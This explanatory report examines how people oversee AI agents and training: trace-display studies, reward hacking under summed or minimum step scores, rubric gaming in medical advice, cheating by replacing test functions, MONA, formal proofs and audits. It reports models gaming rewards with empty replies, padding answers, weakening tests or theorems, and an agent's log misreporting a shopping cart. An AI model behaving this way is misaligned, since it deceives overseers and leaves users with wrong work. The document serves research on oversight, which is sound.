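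At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated reviewers wrote about half of all review comments. The study measures how widely the company used these reviewers, but not how many bugs they caught or how many of their comments were wrong. After June 2025, AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

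### Reading what an agent did

An agent's trace shows how the work was done, which most pull requests don't. It may also be much longer than the result. A request for one price can produce pages of searches, clicks, screenshots and explanations. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, run at Microsoft Research with 12 people each, of how well traces help people catch mistakes. All the participants worked at a large technology company, and the agent, Magentic-UI, carried out tasks in a web browser.

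In the first study, people used the agent with its full log, which listed every action and summarised groups of them. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Most often, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. This happened to six people. Three of them noticed, but none of those three got the correct answer. In another task, the log listed three items added to a shopping cart, and the participant believed it although the cart contained only two.

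People found the log repetitive and tiring to return to after doing something else. But the study had no comparison group, and people were running three tasks at once, so it can't show that the length of the log caused the misses. It does show that a detailed record can contain a small, decisive error without drawing attention to it. The log could also be wrong, as it was about the shopping cart, and a reader could discover that mistake only by checking the cart itself.

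Software can help search the log, but it has some of the same difficulties as people reading code. *ProcCtrlBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic detectors on the logs of coding agents, using 200 cases labelled by people. The detectors were better at finding faults visible in a few steps, such as a repeated action, than at finding faults in how the whole process fitted together. They found 85 per cent of the cases of repeated action, and 86 per cent of their warnings of it were right.

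Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three shorter displays. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main actions in order. The second was a written summary that explained the answer and linked to screenshots. The third omitted the agent's process and listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, along with the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct, and they could still open the full log.

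| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of actions | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Written summary with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The flowchart, which focused most on process, did worst at exposing wrong answers. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps looked reasonable. A sensible sequence can still include a wrong price or a page the agent did not read to the end, and the flowchart showed the sequence more clearly than it showed these mistakes.

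This comparison is better evidence about process versus result than about fine versus coarse detail. The flowchart gave a coarse summary of the process, while the list of requirements broke the result into fairly fine parts. People who used the list also took longer and went back to the full log more often, so some of its advantage may have come from extra checking.

The ranking is uncertain. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. Even if every judgment were independent, the margin of error on the 26-point gap between the best and worst displays would be about 28 points. Each display also had its own set of tasks, so the flowchart may have had the harder ones.

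For the third study, the researchers built a display that combined the requirements and assumptions with the full log. Clicking on a requirement took the reader to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the new display and four with the ordinary log. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77 per cent) with the new display and 35 of 48 (73 per cent) with the ordinary log.

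This small gain came from two right answers that people had wrongly rejected when using the ordinary log. Judging from the published averages, they caught no more errors with the new display, accepting 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each. When they did recognise a wrong answer, they did so faster with the new display, taking an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted also rose with the new display, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7.

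A study of twelve people can show how a display misleads its readers, but it is too small to measure the display's effect on accuracy precisely. If we treat the 48 judgments with each display as independent, the new display could plausibly have lowered accuracy by about 13 points or raised it by about 21. To have a good chance of detecting a 10-point improvement, the researchers would have needed about 265 judgments with each display, or 66 people making four each. The time saved on recognised errors could also be due to chance, and the increase in misplaced confidence is only just statistically distinguishable from no effect.

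A plausible reason for that increase is that the new display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had met according to its own log. If the log was wrong, the tick was wrong too. The display gave readers a more detailed account of the work than before, but much of it still came from the agent under review.

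## How AI systems learn to satisfy detailed checks

Nobody had trained the agent in that last study to earn green ticks. When developers train a model on scores, each update makes it more likely to repeat whatever scored well, so over thousands of attempts even a small flaw in the scoring can shape its behaviour. The fifth premise, that the AI system does not adapt to the checks, can't be true during training, because the purpose of training is to make the system adapt. Finer checks may still help if the easiest way to satisfy them is to do the work well.

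### A worker with two tasks

Economists have studied this problem in employees. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each measured result. The worker chooses how much effort to put into each task to maximise expected pay, minus the personal cost of the effort and a charge for risk if the pay depends on luck.

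Suppose the billing company hires a contractor who spends *a* hours writing tests and *b* hours finding the cause of the fault. The company can measure *a* but not *b*. Neither task is useful without the other, so the repair is worth a × b hundred dollars. The contractor likes both tasks equally and is happiest working ten hours in total. Working T hours instead feels as bad as losing (T − 10)²/2 hundred dollars.

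| Pay | Hours on tests | Hours on the cause | Value of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 5 | 5 | $2,500 |
| Flat fee plus $200 per hour of tests | 12 | 0 | $0 |
| Flat fee plus a third of the repair's value | 6 | 6 | $3,600 |

With a flat fee, the contractor has no reason to favour either task and can divide the time as the company asks. The bonus makes testing pay better than diagnosis, so the contractor stops diagnosing. Even a bonus of $1 an hour would have this effect. A share of the final value is a coarser incentive, but it works best because it rewards both tasks. However, the value may also depend on luck, and a worker who dislikes risk will want more pay in return.

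The bonus does less damage if the two tasks compete less directly. Suppose each extra hour of testing takes only 0.8 hours from diagnosis. A small bonus that adds half an hour of testing then raises the repair's value slightly, to $2,530, but a large bonus that adds four hours cuts it to $1,620. A weak incentive can therefore be better than a strong one or none at all.

Like human workers, language models can earn some rewards more easily than others. This parallel is closer than limited working hours or dislike of risk, neither of which applies to a model, although noisy outcomes do slow its learning. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that rubrics contain such easy rewards, because each item earns a fixed amount however hard it is to satisfy. In medical advice, a reminder to drink water can earn as much as correctly deciding whether someone needs emergency care, and a model can produce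 the reminder far more reliably.

### Step scores that reward padding

Step scores can create a similar incentive, depending on how the training method combines them. In a common method, the model writes several solutions to a problem and a process reward model scores each step. The method then credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all the steps after it:

credit for step t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_n

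If a step's credit is above a baseline calculated from the other solutions, the model becomes more likely to write such a step again.

Suppose one solution has five sound steps that score 0.8 each, for a total of 4.0. Another has eleven steps that restate the problem or announce a plan, also scoring 0.8 each, and one wrong calculation that scores −0.9. Its total is 7.9, so the method ranks the wrong solution higher, and each additional harmless step would raise its total by another 0.8.

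Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, propose using the minimum instead. Each step up to the worst one receives the lowest score in the rest of the solution, and any step after the worst one receives nothing:

credit for step t = min(r_t, …, r_n)

The sound solution is now worth 0.8 and the padded one −0.9. Another harmless step can't raise either figure.

One of the paper's training examples shows the difference between summing step scores and taking their minimum. The solution began with three steps of general thinking, followed by six steps of working that contained errors. Summing made the thinking steps more likely and the incorrect working less likely, which taught the model to discuss problems without solving them. Taking the minimum made all nine steps less likely, especially the step with the first error.

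Cheng and colleagues trained their process reward model on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues had published, then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The table gives the model's average score on five sets of competition-level problems.

| Training signal | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 39.5 |
| Step scores, summed | about 30 |
| Step scores, minimum | 48.3 |
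| Answer key only | 48.3 |
| Step scores, minimum, with an answer key for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

Training with summed step scores broke down after only 25 updates, even when the researchers added the answer key for a tenth of the problems. Training with the minimum step score worked as well as training with the answer key, and needed only about 30 per cent as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one of the problem sets. (The paper gives an average of 49.3 for the minimum alone, but the five scores it lists average 48.3.) The further gain from combining the two signals is less certain, because almost all of it came from one of the five sets, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. Combining them also gave higher scores on two other models, by 2.0 and 2.7 points.

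Using the minimum step score instead of the sum delayed gaming but didn't prevent it. After about 270 updates on step scores alone, the reward from the process model kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model processed the steps in order and couldn't detect that no solution would follow, so it gave these replies high scores. An answer key would catch an empty reply immediately. While summing rewards a model for adding steps, the minimum can reward it for leaving them out, because a solution with fewer steps has fewer chances to contain a bad one.

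In another run, the baseline penalised solutions with more steps, so the model learned to put its whole solution into one step, which defeated the purpose of grading steps.

Both failures support DeepSeek's complaint that models learn to exploit process reward models in training. But the comparison also shows that the same human labels can do great harm or considerable good, depending on whether the step rewards are summed or their minimum is taken.

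### Scoring each turn of an agent

An agent may take dozens of turns before it succeeds or fails, so a score for each turn gives it much more to learn from. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RSPO* with agents that shopped on a simulated website. A reward model scored each turn. It had learned from past attempts to give scores that added up to each attempt's final result. When the researchers trained an agent only on these scores, its success rate rose and then fell, while its reward kept rising.

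This is evidence that optimising a learned score can lower performance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of finer-grained scoring. In this run, the training method added up the scores for each attempt and used only the total. The agent may have exploited errors in the reward model that would also have lowered performance if the model had scored whole attempts directly.

Liu and colleagues got better results by using the turn scores only to explore. They repeatedly trained a copy of the agent on turn scores for three updates and had it attempt the tasks. They discarded the turn scores, scored each attempt by its real outcome, and mixed the most successful attempts into the main agent's training. The main agent saw behaviour it might not have tried by itself, but learned only from outcomes.

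With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised success on the shopping tasks from 65.1 to 70.6 per cent and on simulated household tasks from 69.0 to 74.7 per cent. These gains are uncertain because they are averages of only three runs, and success rates in some conditions varied by 6 or 7 points between runs. But a further test suggests the turn scores mattered. When the exploring copy learned from outcomes too, success on the shopping tasks was 64.1 per cent, no better than with ordinary training.

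Turn-level signals can also teach things that outcomes can't. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, penalised specific bad actions, such as destructive file deletion, while still rewarding the final outcome. A fixed rule identified the bad actions, so there was no learned judge to fool. On a set of tasks in a computer terminal, the penalties cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. Success rates were 9.7 per cent with the penalties and 12.2 per cent without, which is well within the variation between runs. Both rates are very low, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether the penalties would hinder a more capable agent.

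The explanation is that many training methods compare each attempt at a task with the average of several attempts. If four attempts all fail, each scores 0 and the model learns nothing. If one of them also ran a destructive command and lost a point, the average is −0.25. That attempt is 0.75 below average and the others are 0.25 above, so the model learns to avoid the command even though it can't yet do the task. Rewards for progress work in the same way, but only if some attempts get further than others, and on a hard task they may all get stuck at the same place.

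Penalties also need to be combined with an outcome reward. When Li and Shi used penalties alone, success fell to zero in every run, because the safest way to avoid a bad action is to do nothing. They recommend penalising specific harmful actions but never a lack of progress, and giving credit for the proper alternative, such as checking a condition before acting. For the billing agent, training could penalise rewriting customer records without a backup and give credit for making one first.

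### Partial credit for tests

Developers often expect dense rewards, which are more frequent or detailed, to be harder to game than sparse rewards, such as a single pass or fail. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested a version of this idea with a model that wrote programs and could cheat by replacing the function that ran the tests. The sparse reward gave full marks for passing every test and nothing otherwise, while the dense reward was proportional to the share of tests passed.

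The dense reward barely changed the amount of cheating by the end of training. Cheating took over slightly later, but the delay was too small to distinguish from chance. Wong and colleagues suggest that partial credit raised the average score of the honest attempts, so the first successful cheats stood out less.

In this experiment, "dense" meant partial credit for the finished program, so the results don't show what would happen if someone graded each step of the work. The loophole was also the same under both rewards. A model that replaces the test function can pass every test at once, and counting the tests separately doesn't prevent this. A reviewer who looked at the edit could have caught and penalised it. But developers can't safely extend such penalties to everything a model writes, because penalising its visible reasoning can make that reasoning less informative.

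### What models learn from rubrics

Rubric training comes closest to Holmström and Milgrom's model, since a list of items always leaves something out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a 4-billion-parameter model on rubric scores for medical advice, then measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was the model's score on detailed rubrics of the kind used in training. Appropriateness was its score on separate physician-written criteria that were not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly told someone to seek emergency care.

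The researchers also kept the wording of the training criteria the same and changed only how the judge's verdicts became a reward.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of separate items | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups of items, each counted only if all its items hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
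| One score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Training on the usual weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not get lost in a long answer.

Giving one score for the whole list of criteria did better than the weighted sum on both measures. This is strong evidence for a coarser judgment, because the judge read the same criteria in both cases. But the single score recovered only about 38 per cent of the lost appropriateness, so the aggregation rule can't be the whole problem. Length alone doesn't explain the loss either, since shorter answers were hardly more appropriate.

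The researchers could see the bad incentive before training by editing the original model's answers and measuring how the weighted sum changed. Adding the name of a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, and recommending a risky, unnecessary test did not lower it at all. A model could therefore score higher by leaving out the most important advice and mentioning one more medical term.

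A penalty for moving too far from the original model resembles Holmström and Milgrom's weaker incentive. The penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning much.

Errors by the judge can make gaming worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science rubrics with either a weak or a strong AI judge. Three leading models then checked the rubric items that each judge had newly credited. On medical questions, all three rejected 39 per cent of the weak judge's new credits early in training and 65 per cent by the end. For the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. The most common error was to accept an answer that met only part of an item, such as a diagnosis without the required reason for it.

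Even training with the strong judge didn't improve the answers overall. When the three leading models compared answers using the medical rubrics, they preferred the trained model's on 85.8 per cent of questions, but without the rubrics they preferred the original model's on 78.4 per cent. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

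Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this partly to how the rubrics were weighted. About 90 per cent of the weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9 per cent on avoiding errors or unwanted material. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead someone. They trained each version only once, and their analysis of the rubric items shows an association, which doesn't prove that the imbalance caused the decline.

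A rubric can also give uneven weight to the qualities it does cover. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found that some parts of the score systematically fell as the total rose, and that training favoured the qualities with the most items. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes a medical model that began writing long, repetitive answers to match items on its rubric. Its developers then penalised text that contained little information.

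### Evidence that rubric training helps

The judges in the experiments above were all AI models, even where physicians had written the criteria. These models may have given low scores to something that people would have valued. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a judge with a fixed bias can't make quality appear to fall while the training score rises, because the bias shifts every score equally. But a judge that marks down long answers could create that appearance, because the answers get longer as training continues. The experiment with shorter medical answers makes this explanation less likely for the physicians' criteria, but it is more plausible for the preferences that Mahmoud and colleagues measured.

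The best evidence from human judges favours rubric training. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), a model learned to write research plans from rubrics specific to each goal. Machine-learning experts preferred its plans to the original model's in 70 per cent of their judgments, with a margin of error of about 5 points. When the experts were unanimous, they preferred the trained model's plan in 31 comparisons and the original's in 2. They also judged that the trained model's plans met 79.8 per cent of the rubric items, compared with 73.8 per cent for the original's, so its plans did better on both the rubric and overall preference.

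Two other experiments point the same way, though with models as judges. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) found that training on human-written rubrics beat training on a model's overall scores on every benchmark. Adding new criteria during training, based on comparisons of the model's answers, improved the results further. The advantage of rubrics over overall scores contradicts the medical result, in which one overall score worked better. One difference is that the medical judge saw the full list of criteria when giving its score. An overall score may work well only if the judge knows what to look for.

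*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) checked whether its model had learned only to score well with the judge that applied the rubric. Two models from different families scored the answers without seeing the rubric, and both ranked every rubric-trained version above a counterpart trained the same way but rewarded only for retrieval. The gains were small. In one comparison, one judge's scores averaged 0.648 with the rubric reward and 0.637 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

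The type of task may explain much of the conflict. A research plan usually improves when it covers more of the requirements, so the easiest way to gain points also helps the reader. Medical advice can depend on a single decision, and extra material can hide that decision. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar contrast with the same training method. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers couldn't fully explain the improvement in writing, so developers can't yet use the type of task to predict whether a rubric will be safe to train on.

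### Approving a step without rewarding its consequences

Some gaming takes several steps, none of which looks suspicious by itself. Suppose the billing agent weakens a test at action 9, and the faulty program passes that test at action 25. Ordinary training gives action 9 some of the credit for the later success, so the agent learns to weaken tests.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing this credit through "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The overseer looks ahead and scores each action by how good an idea it seems, and training credits the action only with that score, whatever happens later. The overseer can refuse approval if they see that the edit at action 9 weakens the test. If they miss this, they may approve the edit as readily as a harmless one, but the agent has no special reason to choose it.

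Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in simulations that included software development, loan applications and a simple grid world. They found that it can prevent multi-step gaming that ordinary training causes, even when the overseer can't detect the gaming and has no more information than ordinary training uses. This is good evidence that approving individual steps can make oversight safer, and that finer checks don't always give a model more to exploit.

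The protection is lost if the overseer waits to see how the work turns out, or relies on a very accurate forecast of whether they will like the result, because the later outcome then affects the score again and the incentive to manipulate it returns. The overseer has to judge the action by consequences they can foresee and understand themselves. In a blog post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe the aim as producing agents whose long-term plans follow strategies that people can predict.

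Under that restriction, an agent may discover an unusual early action that saves hours of work later, but training won't encourage it unless the overseer sees its value. The agent can also still exploit mistakes within a single judgment, for example by making one edit look more useful than it is.

The process reward model that Cheng and colleagues used also judged every step, but summing its scores ruined the training. MONA's advantage therefore comes mainly from preventing later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions. Someone who approves each of the billing agent's 30 actions but trains it on the total approval still rewards it for actions that set up later approvals.

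## Dividing the work between human judgment and machine checks

Under MONA, someone still has to judge every action. Other arrangements leave most of the details to a machine, or check only a sample of them, and have people decide larger questions, such as what the system should achieve or whether to risk an irreversible action. How much a machine can take over depends on the field. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that programs can verify software and its errors surface quickly, while legal work needs a qualified practitioner to assess it. Machines can take over the most in mathematics, where a computer can check a whole proof.

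### A proof of 17 million lines

A formal proof is one whose every step has been checked against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in principle do this by hand, but Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a computer usually does it because there are so many steps. The proof's author writes it in a language such as Lean, and a program called a kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones under fixed rules.

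The aggregation rule is therefore "all must pass", the same rule that works so badly for human step graders. If a human reader wrongly objected to one line in a million, and the errors were independent, a flawless proof of 17 million lines would have about one chance in 24 million of passing. A kernel applies the same standard to every line, so false alarms don't build up in this way.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of that length, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Human experts check what goes into Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The communities confirmed four things.

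| What had to be true | How people checked it | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement means the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory vetted it | Proving some other claim |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof | Broken or missing code |
| The code proves that statement | Two programs compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's statement | A theorem with the right name and the wrong content |
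| The proof is valid | Several independent checkers accepted it | A bug in one checker |

Only the first check required a judgment about meaning, and people had done most of that work before there was a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced the formal statement for Mathlib. The people who wrote the statement had no reason to distort it to fit a proof, because they didn't have one.

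The last check matters because Lean itself can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to read such claims, mentions an earlier soundness bug, meaning one that could let Lean accept a false proof. Several checkers written in different programming languages are less likely to share such a bug than nine language models are to share a mistake. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is consistent.

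*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists further checks, which Sutherland ran with Anthropic's coding agent. All 175,187 modules compiled, and the main theorems relied on only three standard axioms. Without the axiom check, an author could slip in the conclusion as an assumption. The copy of Mathlib also matched the official one byte for byte. If someone had altered a definition in it, the theorem statement would have looked the same but meant something else.

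### How much people still have to read

The Riemann hypothesis is short to state in Lean because Mathlib already contains the definitions it needs. Other theorems leave people with far more to check. The Xena blog post describes a formal proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

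Some mistakes in a statement show up when someone tries to prove it. The same post includes a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and no proof of it will compile. Axiom's success in proving its theorem is therefore good evidence that the definitions are right, because a copying error would often have made the theorem false.

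A mistake is more dangerous when it makes a theorem easier to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of a model that had to translate a deliberately wrong line of algebra, "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). The model declared x a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false line became provable.

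Such errors are common when models write the statements. Tolmach and Klaus, whose employer sells verification services, cite an agent that got 89.5 per cent of graduate-level statements to compile but produced faithful ones only 60.5 per cent of the time. About a third of the statements that compiled therefore had the wrong meaning. They also warn that rewarding an agent for completing proofs gives it an incentive to weaken the theorem, which the kernel wouldn't detect.

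A faithful statement may also cover less than readers assume. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. According to the Xena post, 290 of them have Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily think so.

One remedy is for people to control what is to be proved while agents write the proof. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) did this for parts of a compression library in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*. Agents built proofs over 1,595 sessions, but people kept authority over the specifications and the mathematical model of the program.

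Dividing the work like this can still leave people with a lot to do. *Verified Implementation of the Next-gen Borrow Checking Algorithm for Rust* (2026) concerns a safety check in the programming language Rust. The researchers first wrote a proof of roughly 100 pages on paper, and they wrote every definition and theorem statement by hand. OpenAI's coding agent then produced the formal proofs in about two weeks. The researchers say this went smoothly because they had already solved most of the conceptual problems.

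### Proofs about software

Formal proof can also establish that a program meets its specification. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A proof covers all possible inputs, including those a fuzz test doesn't try.

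EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that the tested parts of each library finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check for any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs apply only to a mathematical model of one kind of processor running one thread at a time, and they don't rule out other bugs.

A program that never crashes can meet that standard and still charge customers twice. In *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), Anthropic calls this a logic bug, a fault that breaks the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures automated tools detect. The company in the billing example would have to write its own rules into the specification, and each attempt could leave a gap.

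| Specification | Faulty program that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The program never crashes | It charges customers twice without crashing |
| No two charges share an invoice number | It charges customers twice under different numbers |
| No customer pays more than once a month | It never charges anyone |
| Each customer pays once for every day, at the rate in the price table | It uses an out-of-date price table |

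A computer can prove that a program meets any of these specifications, but someone who knows the business has to notice the gaps in them. Reading four sentences is much less work than reading 400 lines of code, though it may take just as much thought.

Proofs also depend on the model of the machine and on everything outside the program. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how agents verified xv6, a small operating system. Its core has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million. The researchers didn't have to inspect the proof, but the work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the processor model the proof relied on. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer fuzzed a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, which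 the proof did not cover.

### Asking only about consequential actions

Most of an agent's actions have no specification to check them against, so some systems choose which ones to show a person. Magentic-UI, the web-browsing agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, asks for approval before it does anything irreversible. If someone wants museum tickets, the agent can search, compare and fill in forms by itself, but it needs permission to pay.

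Selective approval makes dangerous actions more common among the requests a person sees. When one billing repair in ten contains a dangerous command, only about 0.3 per cent of single actions are dangerous. If the system forwards one action per repair, and those include 90 per cent of the dangerous ones, 9 per cent of the requests the person sees are dangerous. That should reduce misses caused by rarity as well as those caused by haste.

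Few studies have measured how well selective approval works. The Magentic-UI studies tested whether people found errors in the agent's work, not whether they answered its approval requests well. In Yan's experiment, people who saw 10 of an assistant's 18 actions blocked no more overreach than people who saw all 18, although the gain might be larger with hundreds of actions. The case for selective approval rests mainly on arithmetic and on the poor results of full approval.

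The method also depends on classifying actions correctly, and an action is reversible in practice only if someone discovers the problem in time. A one-line code change can be reverted, so the agent would classify it as reversible and make it without asking. But if the change undercharges customers and nobody notices for a year, the company may never recover the money.

The approval request also has to show the actual state of the task. The Magentic-UI user believed the agent's faulty log of a shopping cart, so a request before payment would have helped only if it had displayed the cart itself.

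### Random audits

A person can also examine a few cases closely and leave the rest alone. If a fault occurs in a share p of cases and the auditor recognises it with probability d, the chance of finding at least one example in n randomly chosen cases is:

1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ

The table gives the number of audits needed for a 95 per cent chance. The last column assumes the auditor recognises half of the faults, about as often as people in the final Magentic-UI study recognised wrong answers.

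| Share of cases with the fault | Audits if the auditor always recognises it | Audits if the auditor recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Audits can therefore find common faults with few judgments but need many to find rare ones. If a perfect auditor uses all 240 budgeted judgments on finished repairs and finds nothing wrong, the company can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1.2 per cent of repairs are faulty.

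The best unit to sample depends on how faults cluster. If one repair in ten contains a single dangerous command, an auditor has about the same chance of finding one by reading 29 whole repairs (870 actions) as by reading 898 actions picked at random from different repairs. The effort is almost the same, but whole repairs also show the context. If each bad repair contained five dangerous commands, 179 random actions would be enough, provided the auditor could recognise the danger without seeing what came before.

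Auditing doesn't prevent harm in the cases nobody checks. If the company makes 10,000 repairs a year and one in 1,000 corrupts customer records, that is ten harmful repairs a year. An audit of 2 per cent of repairs would include one of them about every five years. Audits suit faults that the company can tolerate for a while and then correct, and approval in advance suits the database command.

In training, a developer can raise the penalty for faking a test to make up for the attempts that auditors don't check. Suppose faking a test earns a model one extra point, auditors check 5 per cent of attempts, and they recognise half of the fakes they check. Faking then lowers the model's average score only if the penalty exceeds 1/(0.05 × 0.5), or 40 points. Penalties this large and rare make training erratic, and a model that could tell which attempts were being audited would still fake tests in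 the rest.

### Marking only the first error

Labelling the first error is a compromise between giving one verdict on a whole solution and giving a verdict on every step. For a 30-step solution, a single verdict has two possible values, a first-error label has 31 (one for each step and one for "no error"), and separate verdicts on every step have more than a billion combinations. A programmer or a model can use the first-error label to find the faulty step, and the grader never has to decide how to treat sound work that follows a mistake.

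Labelling only the first error saves more reading when errors are common. If each step has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, a grader who stops at the first error reads 9.6 of the 30 steps on average. At 1 per cent, the grader reads 26 on average. Labelling only the first error also does not reduce false alarms.

Asking reviewers for the first error also suits proofs better than the work of agents. In the billing repair, a reviewer might stop at action 4, a failed search that did no harm, and never reach the command at action 17 that rewrites customer records. Asking for the first action that caused lasting damage would be more useful, although the reviewer would have to read further.

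### When people and AI judge together

Adding a person to a machine check doesn't necessarily improve it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite as a warning about badly designed oversight. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, but they did better than people working without AI.

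People and AI working together tended to beat either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. People who are good at a task may also be better at judging when to overrule the AI.

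Combinations of people and AI lost performance in tasks that involved making a decision and did better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text. Oversight consists mostly of decisions, so the average result is discouraging. But in most of the experiments, a person saw the AI's suggestion and then answered the same question. Very few had the person and the AI do different parts of a task, as the mathematicians and the Lean kernel did. The meta-analysis is therefore a good reason not to have people repeat checks that a machine does better, but it is weak evidence about giving people separate questions that they are better placed to answer.

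### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI for selecting job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. A company's billing agent would probably not count as high-risk. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

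The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that EU safety law already covered. The digital omnibus, a set of amendments that EU lawmakers negotiated in 2026, postpones these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

Article 14 generally leaves open how fine-grained human oversight must be. It requires measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context, which could mean approving individual decisions, monitoring the whole system, or both. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exemptions in areas such as policing and border control.

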